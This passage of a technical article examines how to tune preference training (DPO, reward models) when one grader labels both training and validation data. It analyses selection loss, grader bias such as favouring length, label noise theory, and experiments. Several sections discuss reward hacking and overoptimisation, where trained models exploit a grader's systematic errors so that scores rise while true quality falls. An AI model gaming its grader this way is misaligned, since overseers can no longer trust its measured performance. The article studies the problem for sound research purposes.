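# Tuning preference training when one grader labels both the training data and the validation set

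## How preference training is tuned, and where the grader enters twice

Preference training is a late stage in building a language model, in which the model learns from comparisons between responses. A grader reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one, and training makes the model more likely to write responses like it. The grader may be a group of people, a language model prompted to choose between the responses, or a reward model, which gives each response a numerical score. Winata, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks*, explain that preference training usually follows supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example responses.

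Preference training has settings that developers must choose, such as how large each update is, how far the model may drift from its starting point and when to stop. They choose them by training several versions and comparing the results on data kept out of training. The grader that labelled the training data often judges this comparison too. This is cheap, and it finds the settings that best teach the model the grader's preferences. But if the grader favours long answers for their length alone, for example, that error affects both the training labels and the validation scores, so a model that has learned to pad its answers will score higher.

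### One tuning run

A run starts with prompts, perhaps 60,000 questions and requests. The starting model writes two or more responses to each, sampled with enough randomness that they differ. Some datasets take the responses from other models instead. The grader compares the responses, and each comparison yields a preference pair, which is a prompt with two responses, one marked as better. The developer sets aside about a thousand pairs and trains on the rest.

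The developer then runs training several times from the same starting model, each time with different settings. The learning rate controls how far each update moves the model's weights. The penalty strength controls how strongly training discourages the model from moving away from its starting point. The number of epochs is the number of passes through the training pairs. Each run also saves copies of the model along the way, called checkpoints, and keeping an earlier checkpoint instead of the last one is called early stopping. A configuration is one full set of these settings plus a choice of checkpoint. The developer computes a validation score for every configuration and keeps the highest-scoring one.

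The grader has now both labelled the training pairs and supplied the score used to pick the winner, either through its labels on the set-aside pairs or through fresh verdicts on new responses. A grader that does both jobs is a shared grader, while a separate grader does only the validation. The two jobs are easy enough to separate in practice. In one set-up in *Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a Llama model with 70 billion parameters picked the better responses for training, and Mistral Large, a model from another company, judged the finished models' win rates.

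### Reward models, KL divergence and DPO

There are two main ways to turn preference pairs into a trained model. The older one fits a reward model first. It assumes that the chance of the grader preferring response $y_1$ to $y_2$ on prompt $x$ depends only on the difference between two hidden scores (the Bradley–Terry model):

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

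Equal scores give a 50% chance, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Writing $y_w$ for the response that the grader marked as better and $y_l$ for the other, training adjusts the reward model to make the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ as small as possible. The language model then writes responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning pushes the language model towards high scores while a penalty pulls it back:

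$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model. The KL divergence measures how far $\pi$ has moved from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. It is the average, over responses that $\pi$ generates, of the logarithm of the ratio between each response's probability under $\pi$ and its probability under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. It equals zero when the two models are identical. A larger $\beta$ keeps $\pi$ closer to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

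Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, explain that the penalty preserves variety in the responses and keeps the model in the region where the reward model is accurate. If the penalty exists because the grader's scores become unreliable far from the starting point, then choosing $\beta$ means deciding how far to trust the grader. When the same grader also labels the validation set, the evidence for that decision comes from the grader itself.

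Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, aims at the same objective without a separate reward model. The starting point is that the objective above has a known solution, in which each response's probability is its starting probability multiplied by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ and rescaled to sum to one. Solving that for $r$ expresses the reward through the language model's own probabilities, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The term cancels when one subtracts the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. What remains is a margin,

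$$m = \log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

which is positive when training has raised the marked response relative to the other one. The DPO loss is the average of $-\log\sigma(\beta m)$ over the training pairs, and ordinary gradient descent can minimise it.

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) gives a formula that illustrates the effect of $\beta$. Suppose 60% of raters prefer response A to response B, so that the odds are 1.5 to 1. A model that solved the DPO objective perfectly would multiply its starting odds of A over B by $1.5^{1/\beta}$. That is a factor of 2.25 at $\beta = 0.5$, about 58 at $\beta = 0.1$, and about $4 \times 10^{17}$ at $\beta = 0.01$. Real runs stop far short of the perfect solution, so the learning rate and the stopping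 point matter too, and at small $\beta$ they do much to limit how far the model moves from its starting odds.

### How much the choice matters

In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models with DPO over grids of learning rates and $\beta$ values. Each run made one pass over 258,622 pairs, with 1,300 pairs held out. For the model with 4 billion parameters, the best and worst configurations ended about 295 Elo points apart. Elo ratings are computed from pairwise wins and losses, judged here by another language model, and a gap of this size implies that the best configuration would beat the worst about 84.5% of the time. The gain from DPO over the starting model was 176 points, but the worst configurations finished below the starting model.

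Developers also can't safely copy settings from another dataset. Mahadik and colleagues found that the configuration that did best on one preference dataset was the worst of the nine they compared on another, for both the 8-billion and the 14-billion-parameter model.

*Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (Najafi and Fyshe, 2025) reports a DPO win rate that fell from about 44.7% to 11.8% over five epochs at $\beta = 0.01$. The model was Llama3.2-1B, and the win rate is against its own starting version, averaged over two language-model judges and corrected for response length. A score of 50% would mean no change, so the model was already worse than its starting version at 44.7%. At $\beta = 0.05$ the same model reached 51.4% late in training. The learning rate was $5 \times 10^{-4}$, more than sixty times the highest in Mahadik and colleagues' grids,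 although Najafi and Fyshe trained small add-on matrices (LoRA) instead of the full weights, which usually calls for a higher learning rate. On an 8-billion-parameter model, $\beta = 0.01$ gave DPO its best result, 64.5%. The drop comes from one small model trained with an aggressive learning rate and no early stopping, so it doesn't show that a small $\beta$ hurts DPO in general.

Other papers report similar but less extreme sensitivity. In *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026), changing one parameter of a DPO variant moved the win rate between 2.4% and 23.5%, compared with 15.1% for the starting model. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) raised $\beta$ from 0.05 to 0.2 for one 70-billion-parameter model because at the lower value the model ended its responses by counting upwards or repeating itself. Reinforcement learning is sensitive too.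 In *Preference learning made easy*, Zhang and Ranganath (2025) tried four values of $\beta$ with a learned reward model on a dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, and the win rates ranged from 54.6% to 70.5% with no steady trend.

The effect is not universal. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) found only modest differences across learning rates and $\beta$ values. The task was to decide whether two sentences are paraphrases, the marked response was the correct label, and the starting model was already strong, which probably leaves less room for a configuration to go wrong. Chance also accounts for some of the spread in any of these comparisons. When Chen, Liu and colleagues repeated DPO on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with three random seeds, the win rate on AlpacaEval (a benchmark of 805 instructions) averaged 25.1%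 with a standard deviation of 6.8 points. Mahadik and colleagues ran each configuration once, so chance may well explain the order of neighbouring configurations, although a gap of 295 Elo points is probably too large to be luck.

### Three validation scores

When there is a reward model, developers tune it using its loss or accuracy on held-out pairs. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the reward model gives a higher score to the response the grader preferred. Zhang and Ranganath's reward models, for example, reached 81% to 83% accuracy. Both measures show how well the reward model predicts the grader, but neither tests the language model that will be trained on the reward model's scores.

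DPO has no separate reward model, so the corresponding score is the DPO loss on held-out pairs. *Cultivating Pluralism* chose its checkpoints this way, and generally ended up with the one after the first epoch. For comparing checkpoints within one run that is at least a consistent yardstick. Across values of $\beta$ it is not, because $\beta$ sits inside the loss. Take a single trained model whose margin $m$ is 10 on every held-out pair. Its loss is 0.31 if one computes it with $\beta = 0.1$ and 0.64 if one computes it with $\beta = 0.01$, although the model and its responses are exactly the same. (An untrained model scores 0.69 at any $\beta$.)

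Mahadik and colleagues tested how well this score predicts benchmark results. Across five model sizes, the configuration with the lowest validation loss fell, on average, a little more than halfway from the best to the worst on a combined set of benchmarks. For the smallest model, it was the worst on the chat benchmarks. The dependence on $\beta$ cannot fully explain this, because when they held $\beta$ fixed and ranked only the learning rates, the correlation between loss and benchmark results still ranged from −0.67 to 0.67 depending on model size.

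A second score is the trained model's preference accuracy, the share of held-out pairs on which it favours the response that the grader marked as better. Chen, Malladi and colleagues separate two meanings of "favours" in the literature. Ranking accuracy counts a pair as correct if the model gives the marked response the higher probability. Reward accuracy counts it as correct if the margin $m$ is positive, which means that training has moved the model in the right direction, even if the marked response is still the less probable one. The difference is large in practice. Well-known preference-trained models had ranking accuracies below 60% on common datasets. Changing $\beta$ in the formula cannot change the sign of $m$, so reward accuracy avoids the unit problem of the loss. But tuning by reward accuracy on held-out pairs still failed for Najafi and Fyshe. It was highest at $\beta = 0.01$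 for every model, including the one whose win rate then fell to 11.8%.

Loss and accuracy share a weakness because both are measured on held-out pairs of fixed texts that the trained model did not write. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses: A is good, B is worse, and C is useless. The starting model writes them with probabilities of 45%, 45% and 10%, and the held-out pair contains A and B. After training, the probabilities are 9%, 1% and 90%. The odds of A over B have risen from even to nine to one, so the loss has fallen and the pair counts as correct, but 90% of the model's responses are now useless. Zhang and Ranganath make this argument in general form and prove that a lower DPO loss need not mean a higher win rate. They add that drawing fresh pairs from the model throughout training would not fully solve the problem, because even then the loss is not equivalent to a win rate.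 This is consistent with measurements by Chen, Malladi and colleagues, in which ranking accuracy and win rate rose together while the model was still near its starting point, but moved in opposite directions once it was far from it.

The remaining score removes this weakness by testing what the model writes. The trained model responds to held-out prompts, and the grader either scores the new responses or compares each with a baseline's response to the same prompt. The win rate is the share of prompts on which the grader prefers the trained model's response. Zhang and Ranganath recommend picking DPO checkpoints by a measure other than loss, with win rate as the natural candidate. Win rate takes more computation, since the model from every configuration has to write responses and the grader has to judge them. In Mahadik and colleagues' study, benchmark evaluation, which was mostly scoring of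 this general kind, took about 29% of the computing time. Win rate also depends more heavily on the grader, which has to judge responses that training has already shifted towards whatever it rewards, rather than the ordinary responses in set-aside pairs.

### What a held-out set holds out

A validation set can be new in four respects, and it is worth keeping them apart.

- The prompts can be new. This guards against a model that has memorised good responses to particular questions. Where a dataset makes several pairs from each prompt, as *Cultivating Pluralism* does with three, the developer has to split by prompt for this to hold.
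- The responses can be new. On set-aside pairs they are new texts from the same sources as the training responses. In a win rate they are the trained model's own.
- The random draw of labels can be new. A tired rater may mark the wrong response today and the right one tomorrow, and a slip in a training label does not repeat itself in a validation label.
- The grader can be new.

A random split gives the validation set new prompts, new responses and freshly drawn labels, but the grader stays the same. Validation can therefore show when a model has fitted noise in its training data. Systematic grader errors, which recur on every response of a certain type, go undetected because they affect the labels in both sets.

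In some cases this does no harm. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, compared training algorithms at the chip company NVIDIA, using one reward model, Nemotron-4-340B-RM, as the grader throughout. They took 120,000 prompts from a collection of real chatbot conversations, sampled several responses to each from the starting model, and had the reward model score them all. They labeled the highest-scoring response as preferred and a random other response as rejected. For DPO and its relatives, they trained for one epoch and saved a checkpoint every 50 updates. To choose among checkpoints and settings, including $\beta$, they had the trained models respond to 1,024 validation prompts and picked the configuration with the highest average score from the same reward model. For the 8-billion-parameter model, they then retrained the chosen configuration on reshuffled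 data and reported results over three runs, on another 1,024 prompts from the same source and on 805 prompts from AlpacaEval.

The tuning generalised well. The 8-billion-parameter DPO model beat its starting version on 71.9% of the validation prompts, 70.5% of the test prompts and 71.6% of the AlpacaEval prompts, so tuning on the validation score had barely inflated it. But the same reward model graded all three sets, and the win rates would agree like this whether or not its judgements were any good.

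That is not a problem for Sun and colleagues, because they define the reward model as the goal. They distinguish an ideal goal (a helpful, honest and harmless model) from a formalised goal that stands in for it, and ask only which algorithm best optimises the formalised goal. Within that question, the reward model's scores are correct by definition, so the shared grader has no systematic error to pass on. When a developer uses the protocol to please human users, however, the reward model is only an estimate of what people want, and it can be wrong. Sun and colleagues saw a version of this problem when they trained a second reward model on the first one's labels and optimised against the second. The second model's scores kept rising while the first one's fell.

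## What a held-out score can detect, mathematically

A validation score mixes a model's quality with its grader's errors, and a little algebra shows which of those errors more validation data can remove. For a configuration $k$, let $Q_k$ be its true quality: its average score over all the prompts that users might send, by the standard the developer actually cares about. The grader's average over the same prompts may be different, and the difference, $B_k$, is the systematic error for that configuration. A real validation set contains only $n$ prompts, so luck adds a third term:

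$$S_k = Q_k + B_k + \varepsilon_k$$

The random error $\varepsilon_k$ comes from which prompts are in the set and from slips that the grader would not repeat. It averages zero, and its typical size shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. The systematic error $B_k$ does not depend on $n$. With enough prompts, the highest-scoring configuration is therefore the one with the highest $Q_k + B_k$, which may not be the one with the highest $Q_k$.

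Selection loss is the cost of that difference. If $\hat{k}$ is the configuration the developer picks and $k^*$ is the truly best one available, the loss is $L = Q_{k^*} - Q_{\hat{k}}$. Once random error is negligible, the winner's total $Q + B$ is at least as high as that of $k^*$, and rearranging gives

$$L \le B_{\hat{k}} - B_{k^*}$$

A grader's systematic error can cause a loss only if it differs between responses. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) points out that a grader that overrates every response by the same amount still ranks them correctly. But there is no general reason to expect the error to be the same for every response. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) describes comparing two models as more fragile than scoring one, because a correction for the judge's errors on one model's responses may not fit the other's. In *Accounting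 for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026), correcting for judge effects on MT-Bench, a chat benchmark, moved the models' estimated abilities in different directions.

In a made-up example, configuration 1 truly beats the baseline on 62% of prompts and configuration 2 on 58%. Configuration 2 pads its answers, so the grader overrates it by 7 points, compared with 1 point for configuration 1. Their expected scores are therefore 65% for configuration 2 and 63% for configuration 1, and a larger validation set makes the wrong choice more likely. Configuration 2 gets the higher score about 62% of the time with 100 validation prompts, about 82% with 1,000, and almost always with 10,000, treating the two random errors as independent. The selection loss is 4 points whenever configuration 2 is chosen.

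### More verdicts from the same grader

Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, tested this on answers of known quality. Each pool held 30 answers to factual questions, assembled from true and false statements, and an answer's quality was the number of correct statements minus the number of incorrect ones. They then padded some of the answers, regardless of quality, with authoritative-sounding clauses that added no content. Fifteen language models compared the answers in pairs, and Xu and colleagues checked how many of the five best answers reached the top five of the resulting ranking. With Llama-3.1-8B as the judge, only half did, and more comparisons didn't help.

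The size of the problem depended heavily on the judge. Rankings from GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8 recovered all five answers, although Xu and colleagues tried GPT-5.1 on only three pools and Claude Opus 4.8 on only one. A strong grader may have very little of this particular bias.

A natural remedy is to estimate the liking for length from the verdicts and subtract it. Xu and colleagues prove that the verdicts don't contain the necessary information. In their model, the chance that the judge prefers answer $a$ to answer $b$ depends on

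$$(\theta_a - \theta_b) + c\,(x_a - x_b)$$

plus a constant for the order in which the answers appear. Here $\theta$ is quality, $x$ is 1 for a padded answer and 0 for a terse one, and $c$ is the judge's liking for padding. Now add some number $\delta$ to the quality of every padded answer and subtract $\delta$ from $c$. The expression stays the same for every pair, so no number of verdicts can distinguish "padded answers are better" from "this judge likes padding". On 48 pools of real verdicts, the fit to the data did not change to four decimal places as they varied $c$, and 26 times as many comparisons made no difference.

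Any correction based on the grader's verdicts alone relies on an assumption, usually that length is unrelated to quality. On data constructed to make this true, the correction raised the share of top answers found with Llama-3.1-8B from 0.50 to 0.82. On machine-written summaries with human ratings, where longer summaries were better on average, the same correction lowered that share from 0.52 to 0.43.

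Xu and colleagues found that $c$ can be measured by giving the judge a terse and a padded version of the same content, because quality then cancels out. A developer can run this check on a shared grader without human labels. But it only works for biases the developer has thought of, and it needs pairs of texts that differ in nothing else that matters.

### Random mistakes keep models in order

Some label errors are harmless. Let $A$ be a model's true preference accuracy, and suppose that the grader marks the wrong response on a random fraction $e$ of pairs. The model agrees with the grader when both are right, which has probability $A(1-e)$, or when both are wrong, which has probability $(1-A)e$. Adding these gives

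$$\text{measured accuracy} = (1-2e)A + e$$

At $e = 0.25$, true accuracies of 80% and 70% become measured accuracies of 65% and 60%. The same straight line relates true accuracy to measured accuracy for every model, and it slopes upwards as long as the grader is right more than half the time, so the models stay in the same order. But the gap between them halves, and the developer needs roughly five times as many pairs to distinguish it from chance.

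*Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (Toner and Storkey, 2024) gives a version of this formula for any number of classes and tests it on a neural network trained to recognise handwritten digits from data in which 36% of the labels were randomly wrong. Throughout training, the network's measured and true accuracies lay almost exactly on the predicted line.

This protection applies to accuracy but not to the DPO loss. *Noise tolerance of learning to rank under class-conditional label noise* (2022) shows that error counts preserve the ranking of models under this kind of noise, while some widely used losses do not. The DPO loss can fail because flipping a label reverses the sign of the margin $m$. Random flips at rate $e$ add $e\beta$ times the average margin to the loss, which penalises confident models. Suppose one model has $\beta m = 4$ on 90% of pairs and $-4$ on the rest, while another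 has $\beta m = 1$ on 80% of pairs and $-1$ on the rest. With correct labels, the first model has the lower loss, 0.42 against 0.51. With a quarter of the labels flipped, it has the higher loss, 1.22 against 0.66, although its measured accuracy is still higher, at 70% against 65%.

Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels*, proved that a validation set with wrong labels can still identify the best classifier. They assume that one of the possible classifiers is perfect, and they make two assumptions about the labels:

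- The chance of each wrong label depends only on the true class, and on nothing else about the example.
- For every true class, the correct label is more likely than any particular wrong one.

Under these conditions, the perfect classifier has the highest accuracy on the noisy labels, equal to the share of labels that are correct. A classifier that comes close to this ceiling must be close to perfect. With two classes and 25% random errors, for example, the ceiling is 75%, and a model that scores 73% must be right on at least 96% of examples.

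A second theorem covers the size of the validation set. For one classifier chosen in advance and 1,000 noisy labels, there is at least a 99% chance that the measured accuracy is no more than 0.048 above the accuracy on unlimited noisy labels. If the developer instead picks the best of 50 configurations, the 50 chances of failure add up and the margin widens to about 0.065, which is still fairly tight.

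The first theorem guarantees the top of the ranking but not the order of imperfect models below it. Toner and Storkey prove that label noise is certain to preserve the whole order, for any models and data, only if every wrong label is equally likely, at the same rate for every example, and less likely than the correct one. In their example, 42% of the labels were wrong and each class was confused with one particular other class. Choosing a decision tree's depth by noisy validation accuracy produced a tree 18% less accurate than the best one. A neural network trained on the same data did not have this problem, because its measured and true accuracies peaked at almost the same time.

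In preference training, the two classes are "the first response is better" and "the second response is better". Chen, Ye and colleagues' second assumption then requires only that the grader be right more often than wrong in each class. Their first assumption is much more demanding, because it fails for any grader whose mistakes depend on the text. The proof needs it to show that, once we know which response is truly better, the model's prediction gives no further information about the grader's label. But a model trained on the same grader's labels learns to predict them, including the predictable mistakes. If the grader makes systematic errors, the model's prediction therefore does give further information about the grader's label, and the proof no longer applies.

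### Mistakes that a model can learn

In this example, the grader is again wrong on 25% of pairs, but always because it prefers the longer response. Model A picks the truly better response on 90% of pairs. Model B picks the response the grader prefers on 90% of pairs. Each model's miss rate is the same on pairs the grader gets right and pairs it gets wrong.

Model A agrees with the grader on 90% of the pairs that the grader gets right and on 10% of those the grader gets wrong, so its score is $0.9 \times 75\% + 0.1 \times 25\% = 70\%$. The same calculation gives model B a true accuracy of 70%. The table adds a third model that imitates the grader perfectly, and shows what all three would score if the grader's errors were random instead.

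| Model | True accuracy | Score if 25% of labels are wrong at random | Score if the grader is wrong on 25%, always favouring length |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 70% | 70% |
| B | 70% | 60% | 90% |
| Perfect imitator of the grader | 75% | 62.5% | 100% |

With random errors, the developer picks A. With the length-favouring grader, a developer who has only A and B picks B and loses 20 points of true accuracy. A developer who also has the imitator picks the imitator and loses 15 points. The grader is right on 75% of pairs in both columns, so the developer could not tell which situation applies even if they knew the grader's accuracy.

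Toner and Storkey have a formula that covers both columns. For each pair $x$, let $g(x)$ be the chance that the model is right and $\eta(x)$ the chance that the grader is wrong, with $e$ as the average of $\eta(x)$. For two classes, their result becomes

$$\text{measured accuracy} = (1-2e)A + e - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(g, \eta)$$

The covariance is positive if the model tends to be right where the grader is wrong, and negative if they tend to be wrong together. For model A it is zero, so its score is the same in both columns. For model B it is −0.15, which adds 30 points to its score. Toner and Storkey doubted that the covariance would be zero in practice, because the models have trained on labels with the same errors. A shared grader makes the problem systematic, because training pushes every configuration towards B.

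The formula also shows that a separate grader can help without being more accurate. If it is wrong on 25% of pairs, but its errors are unrelated to the models' errors, the covariance is zero and it scores A at 70% and B at 60%. A separate grader that also overrates length would bring back much of the problem.

Toner and Storkey prove that even when a grader's errors depend on the text, the best possible model still gets the highest measured accuracy if the grader is more likely to be right than wrong on every single pair. The length-favouring grader doesn't meet this condition because it is reliably wrong on a quarter of the pairs. Errors may also matter less when they are concentrated on pairs of similar quality. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) cites work on text ranking by Brocai and Becker (2026), in which disagreements were mostly about such pairs and so had a limited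 effect on rankings. But it also cites a result from Dorner and colleagues (2025) that a judge's bias can upset a ranking even when the judge's accuracy is high.

A better training or selection algorithm cannot remove the difficulty in general. *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (Im and Grigas, 2023) considers label errors that can depend on both the example and its true class. It proves that in the worst case, a learner with only noisy labels incurs a loss proportional to the average error rate, however much data it has. Avoiding that loss requires either some clean labels or strong assumptions about the data. Validation labels from the same source don't avoid it, because they are more noisy data.

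### Trying too many configurations

A validation score can also mislead in a more familiar way, because a developer who tries many configurations and keeps the one with the highest score tends to pick one whose error $\varepsilon_k$ raised its score. If 50 configurations were equally good, with true win rates near 50% and independent random errors, the best score would be too high by about 3.6 percentage points on average with 1,000 prompts, and by about 0.4 points with 100,000.

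Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, measured how much this matters in ordinary machine learning. They call the configuration with the best validation score so far the leader, and they say overtuning has occurred when the current leader does worse on test data than an earlier one. They also define test regret, which compares the current leader with every configuration tried and equals selection loss if the test labels are correct.

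A reanalysis of seven published collections of tuning runs excluded runs in which tuning had barely improved test performance at any point. About 60% of the remaining runs had no overtuning. In about 10%, overtuning was severe, meaning that the final choice was worse than the first configuration tried.

Schneider and colleagues fitted a statistical model to 14,400 runs, each testing 500 random configurations. For a simple linear classifier tuned for accuracy on a single held-out split, estimated test regret fell from about 1.1 percentage points with 500 examples to less than 0.1 with 5,000. The larger datasets provided more training data as well as more validation data. Repeated cross-validation, which averages over many different splits, also reduced test regret.

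None of these remedies affects $B_k$. The test labels in such studies come from the same source as the validation labels, so a systematic error in that source would not appear as overtuning.

### When a higher score means a worse model

So far the grader's errors have led a developer to choose a worse model from a fixed list. They can also make true quality fall as the developer optimises harder. Not every kind of error can do this. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, consider a proxy score $\hat{X} = X + Z$, where $X$ is true quality and $Z$ is an error independent of it. If both are normally distributed, the expected true quality of a response with proxy score $\hat{x}$ is

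$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat{X} = \hat{x}] = \mathbb{E}[X] + \big(\hat{x} - \mathbb{E}[X] - \mathbb{E}[Z]\big)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

The formula also holds approximately when $Z$ is not normal but stays within narrow limits. The fraction at the end is the share of the apparent gain that is real. If quality and error have equal variance, a response that scores 3 points above average is truly 1.5 points above average. Independent error of this kind exaggerates gains, but expected quality still rises with the proxy score because the fraction is always positive.

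Gao and colleagues did see declines in their simulations, so something else must have caused them. Their main explanation is that optimisation produces responses unlike those the reward model was trained on, and the model scores such responses less reliably. For instance, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, the reward model would keep rewarding length beyond the point where it helps.

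If $X$ and $Z$ are jointly normal but not necessarily independent, the numerator of the formula becomes $\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Cov}(X, Z)$. A decline requires this to be negative, which happens when the error is so strongly tied to low quality that the covariance is below $-\mathrm{Var}(X)$. Suppose the candidates differ only in padding, and each extra paragraph lowers true quality by one point but raises the grader's error by two. The score then rises by one point for each point of quality lost.

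True reward can rise before it declines. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves, under fairly general conditions, that as selection on a proxy gets stronger, true reward either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once. The theorem covers best-of-$n$ sampling, in which a model writes $n$ responses and the sampler keeps the one with the highest proxy score. If true reward rises and then falls, there is one best strength of selection, but the proxy score keeps rising past that point and so cannot be used to locate it.

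Wahi works through an example small enough to calculate exactly, in which two imperfect graders score a model's five possible responses. One grader overrates two rare responses, and the other overrates the most common one.

| Response | Starting probability | True quality | Score from the grader that overrates rare responses | Score from the grader that overrates a common response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
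| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Before any optimisation, the average true quality is 0.3085. Wahi compares three ways of raising the grader's score. The first uses the exact solution of the penalised objective behind DPO to represent training the weights, with $\beta$ gradually lowered to 0.05. The second is best-of-$n$ selection, with $n$ up to 4,096. The third represents rewriting the prompt with a single parameter that shifts probability towards one end of the list or the other, within a fixed limit.

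With the grader that overrates rare responses, training raises true quality to about 0.666, then lowers it to 0.398. Selection peaks slightly higher, at about 0.680, but then falls further, approaching 0.100. Prompting ends at 0.603 because the limited adjustment it allows can't put all the probability on response e. With the grader that overrates the common response, training and selection both make the model worse from the start. Prompting doesn't prevent this either, and ends with a score of 0.870 and a true quality of about 0.042.

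The results for selection matter most for tuning, because selection involves no training and the harm comes only from keeping the highest-scoring response. By the table's numbers, with the grader that overrates rare responses, the best of 8 has a true quality of 0.68 and a score of 0.78. For the best of 64, the score rises to 0.93 while true quality falls to 0.35. Choosing the highest-scoring configuration is the same kind of operation, applied to whole models instead of responses.

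A search over a few dozen configurations is mild selection compared with taking the best of 4,096 samples, but even mild selection can lower true quality, depending on where the grader's errors are. With the grader that overrates the common response, the best of only two samples has a true quality of 0.18, down from 0.31. Wahi chose these numbers to illustrate that selection alone can cause such a drop, and they don't measure how often it happens in practice.

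Limiting how far the model moves from its starting point only partly limits how much the grader overrates it. Wahi uses a standard inequality to show that if the grader's error on single responses varies over a range of width $M$, its average error can grow by at most $M\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. At a KL divergence of 0.02 this bound is a tenth of the range, but at 2 it is the whole range and no longer excludes anything. A model that has moved further can also be overrated less. In another of Wahi's small examples, a model at a KL divergence of 0.013 is overrated by 0.40, while one at 0.280 has moved away from the overrated response and is overrated by only 0.15.

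## Experiments on choosing models with wrong validation labels

When a dataset has both wrong and correct labels, researchers can choose one model using the wrong labels and another using the correct ones, then compare the two on a correctly labelled test set. The difference between their scores is the selection loss. Most of these experiments use classification, in which a model assigns an image or a text to one of a fixed list of classes. The losses range from almost nothing to about 16 percentage points, and the share of wrong labels predicts them poorly.

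### Labels from crowdworkers

*crowd-hpo* (Herde, Lührs and colleagues, 2025) tuned 13 methods for training classifiers on crowdworkers' labels. It used five datasets of songs, photographs, news articles and film reviews, each in seven versions that kept different subsets of the workers' labels. The workers' majority vote was wrong on 11% to 87% of examples, depending on the version. For each method and version, the study tried 50 configurations, scored them by cross-validation and tested the one with the best score. The same workers labelled the training and validation examples, so both sets shared a grader.

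Choosing by correct labels gave the best results on average, but choosing by the workers' labels came fairly close, and both clearly beat the methods' default settings. Herde and colleagues summarise the comparison in ranks, which don't show how much accuracy differed. In a version of their music genre data with one randomly chosen label per song, 47% of the labels were wrong. One method had a test error of 35.5% when tuned on these labels and 33.5% when tuned on correct ones. For another method, the error was 31.4% either way. A third had a slightly lower error with the workers' labels, at 39.0% against 41.1%. Tuning on correct labels can give a worse result by chance, or because cross-validation finds the settings that work best on part of the training data, and these may not be the best for all of it.

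The choice was less reliable in a version that kept a wrong label for every song that had received one, which made 87% of the labels wrong. One method had an error of 80.5% when tuned on these labels, compared with 74.3% when tuned on correct labels and 79.7% with the default settings. Ranking the configurations by several scores and averaging the ranks recovered the better configuration. Some of these scores gave more weight to workers who seemed accurate.

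Two features of this set-up probably helped. Each dataset had between 20 and 203 workers, whose mistakes partly differed. Most of the methods estimate the workers' errors separately, so the classifier is less likely to reproduce them. A language model trained with DPO on one reward model's labels has neither advantage.

In *When does Privileged Information Explain Away Label Noise?*, Ortiz-Jimenez, Collier and colleagues (2023) tuned image classifiers on wrong validation labels and then repeated the tuning with correct ones. They compared five training methods, some of which use information about the annotators. People labelled the first three datasets in the table, and 16 neural networks labelled the fourth. The three accuracy columns show results for an ordinary network, and the last column averages over all five methods.

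| Dataset | Wrong labels | Accuracy without early stopping | Accuracy, chosen by wrong labels | Accuracy, chosen by correct labels | Average gain from correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H, worst labels | 65% | 42.6% | 55.0% | 53.2% | 4.3 points |
| CIFAR-10N, worst labels | 40% | 67.7% | 80.6% | 81.4% | 1.1 points |
| CIFAR-100N | 40% | 55.8% | 60.4% | 60.8% | 0.3 points |
| ImageNet-PI, high noise | 84% | 47.7% | 47.7% | 48.3% | 0.2 points |

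On CIFAR-10N, validating with wrong labels was enough to tell when to stop training, before the network memorised the wrong training labels. Stopping then raised accuracy by about 13 points, and using correct validation labels added less than one more point.

The 84% on ImageNet is weaker evidence than it looks, because there were few distinct options to choose from. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tried only two settings for the ordinary network on ImageNet, and early stopping made no difference. They tried six settings on the CIFAR datasets.

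On CIFAR-10H, the effect of correct labels ranged from a loss of 1.8 points to a gain of 8.5, depending on the method. The validation set had only about 400 images, and roughly two-thirds of their labels were wrong, so random error may explain much of this variation.

### Errors that the models share

Weak supervision replaces human annotators with cheap sources of labels, such as a rule that marks any review containing "excellent" as positive. Such a rule makes the same systematic mistakes in the training set and the validation set.

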